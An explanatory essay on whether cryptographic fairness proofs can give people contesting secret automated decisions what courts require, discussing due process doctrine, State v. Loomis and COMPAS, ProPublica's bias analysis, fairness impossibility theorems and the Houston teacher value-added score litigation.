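# Trade Secrets and the Right to Contest Automated Decisions: Court Rulings and Cryptographic Proofs of Fairness

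## What secrecy protects, what a person needs to contest a decision, and what a cryptographic proof is

Companies and public agencies use computer programs to decide, or to help their staff decide, who gets a loan, a job, a welfare payment or early release from prison. Many owners of these programs treat them as trade secrets and will not show how they work, even to the people the programs score. Courts in the United States and Europe have ruled on what those people may see. Cryptographers have developed zero-knowledge proofs, which let an owner prove a stated fact about a program while keeping the program hidden. This section explains the law and cryptography needed to judge whether a proof that a model is fair could give people what courts have said they are due.

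*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) describes a loan applicant who is turned down by a lender's program. Her rejection letter gives two reasons, a short credit history and too much debt for her income. If she asks how the program made the decision, the lender may reply that its model is confidential. The lender's records may still show a debt she has paid off, or the lender may have changed the program the week before, but the letter would read the same either way. To contest the refusal, she would have to show someone with the power to change it that it is wrong or unlawful, and an explanation alone is not enough for that.

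### Why owners keep programs secret

A trade secret is commercially valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A program's source code, the human-readable instructions programmers build it from, can qualify. The law protects trade secrets from misappropriation, but it allows a rival to invent the same thing independently or work it out by taking apart a product. An owner who lets the secret appear in a public court filing may lose it permanently.

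The most familiar reason for secrecy is fear of competitors. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) describes the case of TargetSmart, a data firm working for Democratic campaigns. TargetSmart showed its code and client information to an investment firm that was discussing a deal. It later alleged in court that the investment firm represented TargetSmart's chief competitor and had leaked the material to that competitor, in breach of a non-disclosure agreement. Even if an owner can prove damages after a leak, the award does not make the information secret again.

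Owners also worry that people will game their programs. If applicants learn that a lender's program adds points for a newly opened savings account, they will open one, and the score will become much less informative. For police and intelligence software, the concern is security, because a suspect who knows how an investigative tool works can avoid it. US courts often shield such tools from disclosure altogether, and prosecutors have sometimes dropped charges rather than comply with an order to reveal one.

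These reasons for secrecy do not apply equally to the refused applicant. She does not compete with the lender, so the only commercial danger is that she, or an expert she hires, might pass the model on. Gaming is a more direct concern because she may apply again, but it is a weaker one where the only way to "game" a factor is to do what the lender wants, such as paying off debts.

Litigation has tools for handling secrets. Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can make the other hand over relevant evidence. A protective order is a court order that lets named people see secret material in a case and limits what they may do with it. In camera review means that a judge or other authority inspects the material without showing it to the other party. Each tool has drawbacks for the person contesting a decision. Bamberger and colleagues point out that protective orders can stop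 lawyers from telling their own clients what they learn, and can restrict access to expert witnesses. When a judge reviews code in camera, the other party can't see it to point out errors. Discovery starts only after someone files a lawsuit, and few people refused a small loan will do that.

### Due process and its limits

The US Constitution forbids government to take life, liberty or property without due process, which means fair procedure, including notice and a meaningful hearing. Judges decide how much procedure each case requires using a test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Eldridge had received federal disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 the state agency that monitored his condition obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, concluded that he was no longer disabled, and wrote to him with its reasons. He replied that he had arthritis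 of the spine, not a strained back as the agency believed. His benefits ended, and he sued, arguing that he should have had a hearing before they were cut off.

The Court weighed three factors:

1. the private interest that the government's action affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will take that interest away by mistake, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the money and administrative effort that more procedure would cost.

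The government won Eldridge's case. Disability benefits do not depend on financial need, so the Court expected a mistaken cut-off to do less damage than the loss of welfare would. The agency relied mostly on written medical reports, which an oral hearing would do little to test, and giving one to everyone who asked would be expensive. Eldridge could still have a hearing after his payments stopped. Justice Brennan dissented, noting indications that by then a lender had foreclosed on the Eldridge home and the family was sleeping in one bed.

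The Court trusted the written procedure partly because a claimant's representative could read everything the agency had relied on, and the claimant could answer the agency's reasons before losing the money. An agency that bases its decision on a secret score removes that safeguard, so it cannot cite the case as authority that written procedures are enough.

There is a passage that helps agencies too. Procedural rules, the Court wrote, respond to the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions." An agency might argue from this that good statistics on a program's overall accuracy should settle the matter. I think — 

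and the Court's own handling of numbers bears this out — that the argument goes only so far. The parties had offered reversal rates running from 3.3 to 58.6 percent, depending on which decisions they counted, and the U.S. Supreme Court replied that bare statistics rarely measure the fairness of a process. It put the essence of due process in individual terms: notice of the case against a person, and an opportunity to meet it.

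All of this binds only government. A private lender owes a rejected applicant only what statutes and its own contracts require. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires disclosures after an adverse decision and a way to dispute records, and Stewart cites the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act as sources of similar protections. State privacy laws had added little by early 2024. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey et al., 2024), a set of recommendations that followed a workshop with officials, companies and advocates, counted twelve states with laws on automated "profiling". None of those laws gave consumers a right to challenge the accuracy of an automated decision.

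Many cases fall between the two regimes because an agency buys its program from a vendor, so the agency owes due process while the vendor holds the trade secret. Landau and colleagues propose that purchase contracts bar contractors from using trade secrecy to obstruct a challenge.

### Six things a person may need to check

The law on notice and hearings is older than these programs, but it already indicates what a person must be able to check. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court required New York City to hold a hearing before cutting off a recipient's welfare payments. The recipients said the city had relied on wrong facts or misapplied the rules to their cases. The Court held that the agency must disclose its evidence so that the recipient can show it to be untrue, must state its reasons, and must provide an impartial decision maker who took no part in the original decision.

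Legal scholars have since tried to extend this tradition to automated decisions. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) observe that US proposals concentrated on regulating systems in advance, and they argue for also giving individuals a right to contest decisions, modelled on due process. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation already includes such a right. Kaminski and Urban sort contestation schemes along two axes. The first runs from rules, which fix details such as deadlines in advance, to standards, which leave the details to whoever applies them later. The second runs from schemes that mainly provide procedure to schemes that also establish substantive rights. A scheme that guarantees a loan applicant a reply within thirty days, but no particular outcome if she proves the lender wrong, is mainly procedural.

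These sources and the kinds of error that Landau and colleagues list raise six questions about the input data, the program version, the correctness of the code, the validity of the rule, the reasons for the result, and who can correct it.

Input data is the simplest thing a person needs to contest a decision. Bellovin's *Contestability* cites *Barry v. Lyon*, a 2016 federal appeals court decision in a case where a state had denied benefits because of a wrong database entry. A person can catch such an error by reading her own record, without seeing any of the program.

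The program version matters because owners change their software. A lender might test a model in March, alter it in April and score an applicant with the altered model in May. The March test results would then be weak evidence about her score. Landau and colleagues therefore want agencies to be able to reproduce any decision when someone challenges it, with records of which version was running and what parameters it had learned.

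Even the right version of the code can contain a mistake, and true data won't fix it. For example, a lender's written policy might be to count each monthly debt once, while the code counts a car loan twice whenever two credit bureaus report it. This is a problem with the code's correctness, and it corresponds to the misapplied rules in *Goldberg*. A federal court in Houston faced a version of this problem when teachers could not verify the secret scores that put their jobs at risk.

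Whether the rule is valid is a separate question, because code can carry out a bad rule flawlessly. If the law promises treatment that is a "medical necessity" and a program checks four criteria, a patient may meet the legal standard in a way the program doesn't check. Landau and colleagues argue that she must be free to make that case to the reviewer. Whether a score predicts what its owner claims, and whether it discriminates unlawfully, are also questions about validity.

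To show why reasons matter, Stewart gives the example of a person who learns only that her risk score was 0.73. Without knowing the threshold or the factors that moved the score, she cannot tell which fact to dispute. Notice must give her enough information to work out what evidence would help.

Finally, a person contesting a decision needs access to someone who can correct it. New York let welfare recipients write in or speak to a caseworker, but not appear before the official who made the final decision, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that this omission made the procedure constitutionally inadequate. Private systems can also fail at this point, as when a credit bureau admits an error but leaves the record unchanged.

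How far access to evidence changes outcomes is hard to measure. Stewart coded 168 legal disputes over automated decisions from 2012 to 2025. Among the disputes that had ended, challengers who obtained at least some evidence won 101 of 109, while those who obtained none won one of 11. Stewart concedes that selection almost certainly explains much of this gap, and a single person did all the coding. In borderline cases, the coding rule also credited challengers with partial access if they could state a specific, testable claim about the program, so the measure of access partly reflects the strength of the case. Challengers with full access still lost six disputes with online platforms because a US statute known as Section 230 shields platforms from liability.

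Stewart proposes letting people submit altered inputs to see whether the result changes. This would help people understand the reasons for a decision and might expose a coding error, without requiring the owner to hand over the model. It would not help an owner whose main worry is that applicants will game the program, since they could use the same queries to learn which inputs produce a favorable result.

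### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptography offers another way to test a hidden program. The basic tool is the commitment, a value that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. Bamberger and colleagues compare it to a locked box: the owner puts a document inside, hands over the box and keeps the key. In symbols, the owner takes a message m (here, the model) and a random number ρ, and computes

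com = Commit(m; ρ).

The owner publishes com and keeps m and ρ secret. A commitment scheme must be *hiding*, meaning that com reveals nothing about m, and *binding*, meaning that the owner cannot feasibly open the same com later to show a different m. Hiding depends on the random number ρ. Without it, anyone who suspected that a lender's cut-off was a whole number under 1,000 could compute the commitment to each candidate and look for the match.

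A zero-knowledge proof is a protocol that lets a prover convince a verifier that a precise statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else. Bamberger and colleagues adapt an example from the mathematician Ron Aharoni. A man claims that he can tell at a glance how many needles are on a pine tree. His friend doubts it, so while he looks away she pulls off a handful, hides it, and asks how many she is holding. If he really can count the needles on the tree, he counts them again, subtracts, and answers correctly. She then checks his answer by counting the needles in her hand.

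The example has the three properties that cryptographers require. *Completeness* means that a true claim passes, and a man with the ability will always give the right number. *Soundness* means that a false claim fails except with a very small probability. If the handful is equally likely to hold any number from 1 to 200, a bluffer has a 1 in 200 chance of passing one round and a (1/200)³ chance, or one in eight million, of passing three. *Zero knowledge* means that the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the claim. The friend hears only the number of needles in her own hand, which she could have counted without him, and never learns how many are on the tree.

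Cryptographers can construct a zero-knowledge proof for any true statement that a computer could check if given the secret. General-purpose methods often take a great deal of computing, while specialised ones need less. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes how this might work for an insurer that approves or denies claims with a private model. The insurer publishes a commitment to the model, and an auditor tests the committed model and approves it. When a customer files a claim, the insurer sends back the decision with a proof of inference, which is a zero-knowledge proof that the output came from running the committed model on that customer's input. If the insurer had swapped in another model, it could not produce a valid proof.

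A proof covers only the exact statement written into it. The insurer's statement is roughly "the model inside this commitment, given this input, returns *deny*". A customer who knows which commitment the auditor approved can use the proof to check that the insurer ran the approved version of the program. The proof doesn't show that the input is true, so it will still verify if the insurer's file records an operation the customer never had. It also doesn't show that the model follows the policy it is supposed to follow, or that the policy is lawful.

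Bamberger and colleagues, who favour wider use of these proofs, say that a proof run on false data is meaningless for the legal dispute. Something outside the cryptography, such as an auditor or a court order backed by contempt, has to ensure that the committed data match the real data. The parties must also agree beforehand on what the proof will establish. Fixing that statement early makes tampering harder, but it also makes an honest mistake in the statement harder to correct. People who see less of a program are also less likely to notice a fault that nobody thought to look for.

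### Fairness as a statement to prove

A proof that a model is "fair" needs a definition of fairness that a computer can check. Write h(x) = 1 if model h approves a person with data x, and h(x) = 0 if it refuses. Group fairness concerns results across groups. One common version compares approval rates in groups A and B:

|P(h(x) = 1 given group A) − P(h(x) = 1 given group B)| ≤ ε,

where ε is the largest gap that the auditor will tolerate. If a lender approves 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the gap is 0.15, and the model fails at ε = 0.10.

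Individual fairness is the property that people who are alike in relevant respects get the same result:

if d(x, x′) ≤ δ, then h(x) = h(x′).

Here d measures how different two people are, and δ sets how close they must be to count as alike. Most of the argument is over how to define d. The formula doesn't specify this, so somebody has to decide whether two applicants with the same income but different postcodes are alike.

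A model can satisfy one definition of fairness without satisfying the other. A lender that approves half the men and half the women meets the group measure, even if it refuses one woman and approves a man with an identical file. Most cryptographic work on fairness concerns group fairness. Of the nine certification schemes that Luck and colleagues reviewed, three certify group fairness and one certifies individual fairness. Such schemes usually produce a fairness certificate, which is a statement, backed by a proof, that a committed model meets a stated measure. In many schemes the auditor computes the measure on an audit dataset, the records chosen for the test, and the certificate may hold only for those records.

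Neither formula depends on whether a decision was correct. A model that refuses every applicant has an approval gap of zero and treats all similar people the same, so its owner could prove to any refused applicant that it satisfies both definitions.

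## Sentencing and parole by a secret risk score: State v. Loomis

The best-known American ruling on secret risk scores is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The scores in the case came from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a program that Northpointe, now trading as equivant, sells to courts and prison systems. Staff enter information from a person's criminal file and an interview. The program compares the person with a reference group and gives three risk scores from one to ten, for reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending.

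Prosecutors in La Crosse County believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other charges on the understanding that the judge could still consider them. Loomis scored high on all three scales in the report the judge received before sentencing. The report also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The prosecutor urged the judge to use them anyway. In ruling out probation, the judge cited the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history on supervision and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized." The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and five on supervision.

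Loomis could see his scores on a bar chart, along with 21 questions and answers about his criminal history. Northpointe withheld how COMPAS calculates scores and weighs each factor, calling this information a trade secret. At a later hearing, David Thompson, an expert witness for Loomis, testified that the judge could not know whether the program had compared Loomis with people in Wisconsin, New York or California.

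### Checking the answers without the weights

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing on three due process grounds. He argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information and could not test the accuracy of a secret formula. He also argued that a score based on group data denied him an individualized sentence, and that COMPAS improperly took his sex into account. The court rejected all three arguments, and no justice dissented.

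For his argument about accuracy, Loomis relied on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which a trial judge imposed a death sentence based partly on a report that the defence never saw. The Wisconsin Supreme Court found the comparison imperfect because Loomis and his judge had the same copy of the risk assessment. He could verify the listed answers, which included twelve arrests and four new charges or arrests while on probation. He could also argue that other facts about him showed the scores were wrong.

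This works for only one kind of mistake. Suppose the report had listed twelve arrests when Loomis had nine. He could have pointed out the error, but he could not have shown how it affected his score. If the program added one point per arrest up to a maximum of five, the correction would change nothing. If it added half a point per arrest without limit, the correction would lower his raw score by 1.5 points, which might move him out of the high-risk range. The judge knew no more about the formula than Loomis did, so neither could have known whether the correction mattered.

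Even the check on inputs was incomplete, because the 21 answers covered only criminal history. The court cited a Northpointe manual that describes the risk scores as resting largely on criminal history, with limited use of changeable factors such as criminal associates and substance abuse. ProPublica's 2016 investigation, *Machine Bias*, described 137 questions behind the company's scores. *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant's later reply to academic critics, objected that most of the 137 items concern a person's needs and play no part in the risk model. A defendant who checked every answer would therefore still not know which ones had affected his risk score.

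Loomis also contended that COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor. The state replied that it only compared men with other men. Neither side could settle the point, because the method was secret. The court ruled that taking sex into account made the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on it. Checking the questionnaire could not have helped him, because he did not dispute the entry for his sex. He needed to know the rule that COMPAS applied to that entry in order to challenge its validity.

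### A score that may inform but not decide

The court also barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be. A score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community, and the judge must explain what other factors independently support the sentence. The court answered the complaint about group data on the same grounds, reasoning that a score would raise a due process problem if it settled the matter alone but adds useful information when a judge weighs it with everything else.

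The limits are hard to apply when a defendant faces either probation or prison. A judge who decides that the defendant cannot live safely in the community has, in practice, decided to imprison him, yet the court allows COMPAS to inform the decision about safety and forbids its use to determine whether he goes to prison. Loomis's own judge mentioned the scores while ruling out probation. The Wisconsin Supreme Court still concluded that the judge had given them "little or no weight," because he said at a later hearing that he would have passed the same sentence without them. The record gave this some support, since the judge had cited other reasons and Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if nobody had mentioned COMPAS. But a judge's account of his own reasoning, given after the defendant has objected, is very difficult to disprove. Chief Justice Roggensack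 wrote separately to stress that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, which is difficult to verify for the same reason.

The last safeguard was a set of written cautions for every presentence report that contains a COMPAS assessment:

- Northpointe has invoked secrecy to withhold how the program weighs factors and determines scores.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals.
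- Some studies have raised questions about whether the program disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk.
- The program uses a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin's population.
- Its intended users were corrections departments, not sentencing judges.

These cautions give a judge reasons to doubt a score but no way to work out how far to discount it. The research before the court conflicted. A 2012 New York study found COMPAS's accuracy satisfactory. A 2007 report for California's prison system found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending there. A 2010 study for the same system judged it reliable, although its scale for violence fell short of the usual standard. Justice Abrahamson, who joined the ruling, wanted judges to go further and assess the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She recalled that the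 justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS works and got few answers. She wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get" but had refused, over her objection, Northpointe's request to file a brief.

Loomis then petitioned the U.S. Supreme Court. His petition, which *Weaponization of Trade Secret Law* (2024) cites, argued that the trial court had used the assessment as a basis for imprisoning him. The Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so it has never ruled on whether due process permits a secret score at sentencing.

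### Glenn Rodríguez and question 19

Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner, was meanwhile trying to challenge a single answer in his COMPAS assessment. Rebecca Wexler, then a lawyer at the Legal Aid Society of New York City, told his story in *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017). Rodríguez had spent 26 years in prison for his part, at sixteen, in an armed robbery in which an employee died. He had trained service dogs, taken college classes and gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction. In July 2016 the board denied him parole, citing his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct among its concerns.

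New York's version of the questionnaire recorded a prisoner's official disciplinary history, and the evaluator also had to answer question 19, "Does this person appear to have notable disciplinary issues?" Rodríguez's evaluator ticked yes. Rodríguez could see the answer and cite his clean record to dispute it, the opportunity that the Wisconsin court thought sufficient for Loomis. But Rodríguez could not learn from Northpointe how much the answer affected his score.

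Rodríguez found this out by comparing printouts with other prisoners. One man's answers matched his except on question 19. When another man's evaluator changed that answer from yes to no, that man's score fell from 8 to 1. The hidden formula might have treated Rodríguez's record differently, but the drop was good evidence that the answer mattered a great deal. Few prisoners could gather such evidence, but Rodríguez had been in prison long enough to know people with similar histories who would show him their files.

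The staff member responsible for Rodríguez's assessment agreed in writing that the answer should change and that the parole board should not see the old version again, but nobody produced a new one. Rodríguez filed a formal grievance and went before the board in January 2017 with the same high score. The commissioners released him anyway because of his youth at the time of the crime and his chance to rebuild his life.

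Publishing the weights would have saved Rodríguez from having to compare other men's files, but he would still have needed someone to run the assessment again. A proof of inference would have helped even less, because it would only have confirmed that the approved program gave a high score when the evaluator answered yes. Stewart's proposal to let people submit altered inputs fits his problem better, because it would have given him an official comparison based on his own file.

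### ProPublica's test and the vendor's reply

Neither Loomis nor Rodríguez could show how COMPAS treated people in general. ProPublica tried to do that without the formula, and *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes its method. The reporters used Florida's open-records law to obtain the 2013 and 2014 scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, and kept only the scores that the county had produced before trial. They matched these with criminal records by name and date of birth, then checked who had been arrested again within two years. They counted scores of 5 and above as "higher risk."

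The two most important error rates were the false positive rate, which is the share of non-reoffenders whom COMPAS had labelled higher risk, and the false negative rate, which is the share of reoffenders whom it had labelled low risk. ProPublica's counts for Black and white defendants follow.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Did not reoffend, labelled low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
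| Did not reoffend, labelled higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, labelled low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, labelled higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those labelled higher risk who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

Northpointe based its defence on the kind of comparison in the last row. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) explains that the company argued for predictive parity, which requires a high-risk label to be right equally often in each group. COMPAS came close to meeting this requirement. ProPublica answered that Northpointe's comparison reflected the view of the judges who use the scores, and that the program looked very different to the people it had wrongly classified as future criminals.

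*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the reporters had kept too many reoffenders in their two-year sample, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The mistake also affected the share of labelled people who reoffended, on which Northpointe relied, but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates. Both sides' figures count arrests, so they miss crimes that the police never discovered and include arrests of innocent people.

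### Why the two measures conflict

The dispute persisted because both sides' calculations could be right. For example, a program might score two groups of 100 people, with 50 future reoffenders in group A and 20 in group B. It flags 60 percent of the future reoffenders in each group, and three-quarters of the people it flags in each group reoffend.

In group A, the program flags 30 people who will reoffend and 10 of the 50 who won't, a false positive rate of 20 percent. In group B, it flags 12 people who will reoffend and 4 of the 80 who won't, a rate of 5 percent. In both groups, 75 percent of the people flagged will reoffend, but a person who won't reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

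If the program's owner equalises the false positive rates by flagging more people in group B, the number of people flagged there who will not reoffend rises from 4 to 16. Only 12 of the 28 people flagged in group B, or 43 percent, will reoffend, so a flag no longer indicates the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups.

Chouldechova gives the general relationship. Write p for the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends; PPV for the share of flagged people who reoffend; and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. Then

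FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If a program's positive predictive value is the same for two groups but their reoffending rates differ, its false positive and false negative rates cannot both be the same for the two groups, as long as the program flags someone and makes some mistakes. In the Broward data that Chouldechova used, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. Some imbalance was therefore unavoidable, although the equation relating these rates does not determine how large it had to be or which type of error it would affect.

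A similar conflict arises when a program gives probabilities instead of labels. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) considers three conditions. The first is calibration, which requires, for example, that about 30 percent of the people given a probability of 0.3 reoffend in each group. The second is that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that non-reoffenders do. The paper proves that a program can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or both groups reoffend at the same rate.

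The core of the argument is short. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, p. Let y be the average score of the group's reoffenders and x that of its non-reoffenders. Then

p = p·y + (1 − p)·x, and so p·(1 − y) = (1 − p)·x.

Two groups with different values of p can share the same x and y only if both sides of the equation are zero, which means x = 0 and y = 1. The program must then predict every person's outcome with certainty and always be right. Kleinberg and colleagues show that approximate versions of the conditions conflict in much the same way, and that replacing the program with human judges would not avoid the problem.

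Anyone who certifies a risk score as fair must therefore choose a measure first. If an auditor tested COMPAS on ProPublica's counts and allowed a gap of up to 0.05 between groups, the program would pass on predictive parity, where the gap is 0.04, and fail on false positive rates, where it is 0.21. It would also fail if the auditor compared the shares of each group that get the higher-risk label, which are 59 percent and 35 percent. Northpointe could obtain an accurate fairness certificate for the first measure while its critics correctly reported that the program fails on the other two. A zero-knowledge proof of group fairness could establish the result for whichever measure its designers chose, but not which measure they should choose. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. If the vendor chooses, it has a reason to pick a measure that its program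 already passes.

### Secrecy after Loomis

*The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) argues that the fairness debate has stalled because definitions of fairness conflict, and that transparency is more important and easier to achieve. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, later got a chance to examine COMPAS itself when people serving life terms in New York for crimes they had committed as minors sued the state's parole commissioners. They alleged that COMPAS sometimes counted an offender's youth against him. One of them, L'Mani Delima, had committed his crime at thirteen, had a high score for violence and had been denied parole three times.

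Checking the inputs did not help Delima, because nobody disputed his age. In *Flores v. Stanford* (2021), a magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York explained that Northpointe had confirmed that age affected the scores but had not revealed how much. The judge had already ordered the company to hand over its regression models for general and violent reoffending, along with the data on its reference group. Northpointe objected to letting Rudin see them, saying this would threaten its "very existence" and that Rudin had said the company should go out of business. The judge gave Rudin access under a protective order, because Rudin had never worked for a competitor and the plaintiffs' lawyers could not understand the models without an expert.

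The plaintiffs themselves may not see the material or discuss it with their lawyers. The decision also rests on civil discovery rules and does not hold that due process entitles a prisoner to the weights. In 2019, the same court had allowed the plaintiffs' due process claim to proceed without finally deciding it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Flores v. Stanford* page, the case was in mediation in May 2023 and was still listed as ongoing in June 2026. New York's parole board was still using COMPAS when *Prof. Martha Rayner Says “Parole Board should not be able to outsource”* (Fordham Law News, 2023) reported a law professor's criticism of its opacity.

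ProPublica's *An algorithm deemed this nearly blind 70-year-old prisoner a “moderate risk”* (2025) reports on a Louisiana law under which a risk score can bar a prisoner from parole. Calvin Alexander had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and kept a clean disciplinary record, but a "moderate" score made him ineligible, so the parole board could not consider any of this. The Wisconsin court's rule that a score may not decide a sentence did not protect him because it applies only to sentencing in Wisconsin.

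In 2019, Idaho opened the data and records behind pretrial risk tools to public inspection. The statute, section 19-1910 of the Idaho Code, also entitles a defendant to review all the calculations and data behind his own score, and it bars a tool's builders and users from invoking trade secrecy to block discovery in a criminal case. A defendant in Idaho can therefore find out how a wrong answer affected his score, which Rodríguez could only infer. The law covers only pretrial tools, so it would not have helped Loomis at sentencing or Rodríguez before the parole board.

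## Secret value-added scores and the dismissal of Houston teachers

In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin court allowed judges to consider a secret score on the understanding that they would have other reasons for their sentences. Houston's school district gave its secret scores a bigger role. From 2012, it listed low scores as a reason not to renew a teacher's contract, and it set a target for how many low-scoring teachers should leave. The company that calculated the scores kept its method secret from both the district and the teachers.

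Nine teachers and their union sued. The district asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, which a court can give when no factual dispute needs one. Both sides had agreed to let Stephen Smith, a magistrate judge of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, decide the case. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), he refused the request on the claim that the district had denied teachers fair procedure and granted it on all the others. His refusal meant that the teachers had enough evidence to go to trial on that claim, not that they had won it.

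### How test results became a rating

The district bought its scores from SAS, a private software company. SAS's Educational Value-Added Assessment System, or EVAAS, is a value-added model. Such models use annual standardised tests to estimate how much each teacher contributes to pupils' progress, as Brookings explains in *Can a teacher really impact student height?*

Most of the details of EVAAS are secret, but the opinion gives the main steps. SAS compared the average growth in test scores among a teacher's pupils with the state average for the same grade or course. It then divided the difference by its standard error, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. In simplified form:

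Teacher Gain Index = (average growth of the teacher's pupils − state average growth) / standard error.

The index put each teacher in one of five bands.

| Teacher Gain Index | Rating |
|---|---|
| 2 or more | Well above |
| 1 to just under 2 | Above |
| −1 to just under 1 | No detectable difference |
| −2 to just under −1 | Below |
| Less than −2 | Well below |

Suppose the scores of a teacher's 25 pupils grow on average by 4.02 points less than the state average, with a standard error of 2. Her index is −4.02/2 = −2.01, which puts her in the bottom band. If one pupil had scored one point higher, the class average would have risen by 0.04 and her index would be −3.98/2 = −1.99, in the band above. Jesse Rothstein, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, and an expert witness for the teachers, wrote that there is no meaningful difference between those two numbers.

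In Houston the difference could matter a great deal, because the school board's monitoring system set the cutoff for "ineffective" teachers at −2.00. The district aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it evaluated principals partly on this goal. It never came close to meeting it, but 20 to 25 percent of those teachers left in each of the three school years from 2011 to 2014. Pupils' results made up half of a teacher's overall appraisal for most of this period.

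Smith disagreed with the district's claim that it had never dismissed anyone solely for a low score. Four teachers had received letters saying that the board had accepted a recommendation to terminate them for poor pupil progress or low value-added scores. The union's president identified twelve members whose contracts the district had moved to end because of their scores, and all twelve resigned, retired or accepted another post before any formal proceedings. Because the teachers wanted an order stopping the practice, not damages, they had to show only a realistic danger of losing their jobs. Their contracts gave most of them a property interest in those jobs, so due process applied.

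### A score that teachers could not reproduce

Under Texas law, a teacher facing dismissal could bring a representative, hear the evidence, cross-examine witnesses, present her own case to a hearing examiner and address the school board. The federal appeals court for Texas also required the district to tell her the cause for dismissal in enough detail for her to show any error in it. The teachers argued that the district could not meet this requirement while the calculation of their scores was secret.

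Each teacher received general descriptions of EVAAS, a list of the pupils linked to her and the percentage of their instruction for which she was responsible. She could check the list for pupils she had never taught, but she could not get the full set of test scores behind her rating, and the district conceded that any attempt to replicate the rating would fail. The district also admitted that it had never audited the EVAAS scores or paid anyone else to do so.

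Rothstein had far more access than any teacher. After months of negotiation over a strict protective order, SAS let him view its code on a laptop in its lawyer's office in San Francisco, according to *Houston Lawsuit Update, with Summary of Expert Witnesses' Findings about the EVAAS*, a VAMboozled! post by Audrey Amrein-Beardsley, the teachers' other expert. He still could not reproduce the scores. He blamed the limited information the district had supplied about the model, and said each score depended on the results of all the other pupils in the district and, in some grades and years, in the state. An expert can learn how a program processes data by reading its code, but he also needs to run it on the same records to reproduce a score.

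That dependence made mistakes hard to correct. The district explained in its list of frequently asked questions that a teacher could not have her score recalculated because SAS would have to rerun the analysis for the whole district, the district would have to pay for it again, and every other teacher's report might change. Smith was troubled that the district put cost before accuracy, and more troubled by what he called the system's "house-of-cards fragility."

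An error in one class's data can lower another teacher's rating. Suppose, to simplify, that a comparison group contains 100 teachers with classes of equal size, and a clerk's mistake adds 20 points to the average growth of one class. The group's average rises by 0.2. Another teacher, whose own records are correct and whose standard error is 2, falls 0.2 points further behind the average, so her index drops by 0.1. If it was −1.95, it becomes −2.05, and she moves into the bottom band. Inspecting her own pupils' records would not reveal the mistake.

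### The right to test the evidence oneself

Smith took the governing rule from the Fifth Circuit's decision in *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1982). In 1980 James Banks and Harold Faulkner, air traffic controllers in Fort Worth, gave urine samples after a supervisor suspected them of using drugs. A private laboratory reported cocaine in both samples, and the agency dismissed the two men. Their lawyer asked for the samples so that someone else could test them, but the agency had let the laboratory throw them away.

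The agency replied that the controllers could cross-examine the laboratory's director and criticise its general methods. The Fifth Circuit thought this a poor substitute for retesting the samples. The laboratory's results were the only evidence of drug use, and it might have mixed up, damaged or badly tested the samples. A hostile witness describing normal practice could not rule out those errors for these two samples. Due process therefore required an opportunity for the controllers "to test on their own behalf." Since nobody could now do so, the court excluded the results and reversed the decision upholding the dismissals. It also held that an agency must make sure that evidence it intends to rely on is preserved, even when a private company holds it.

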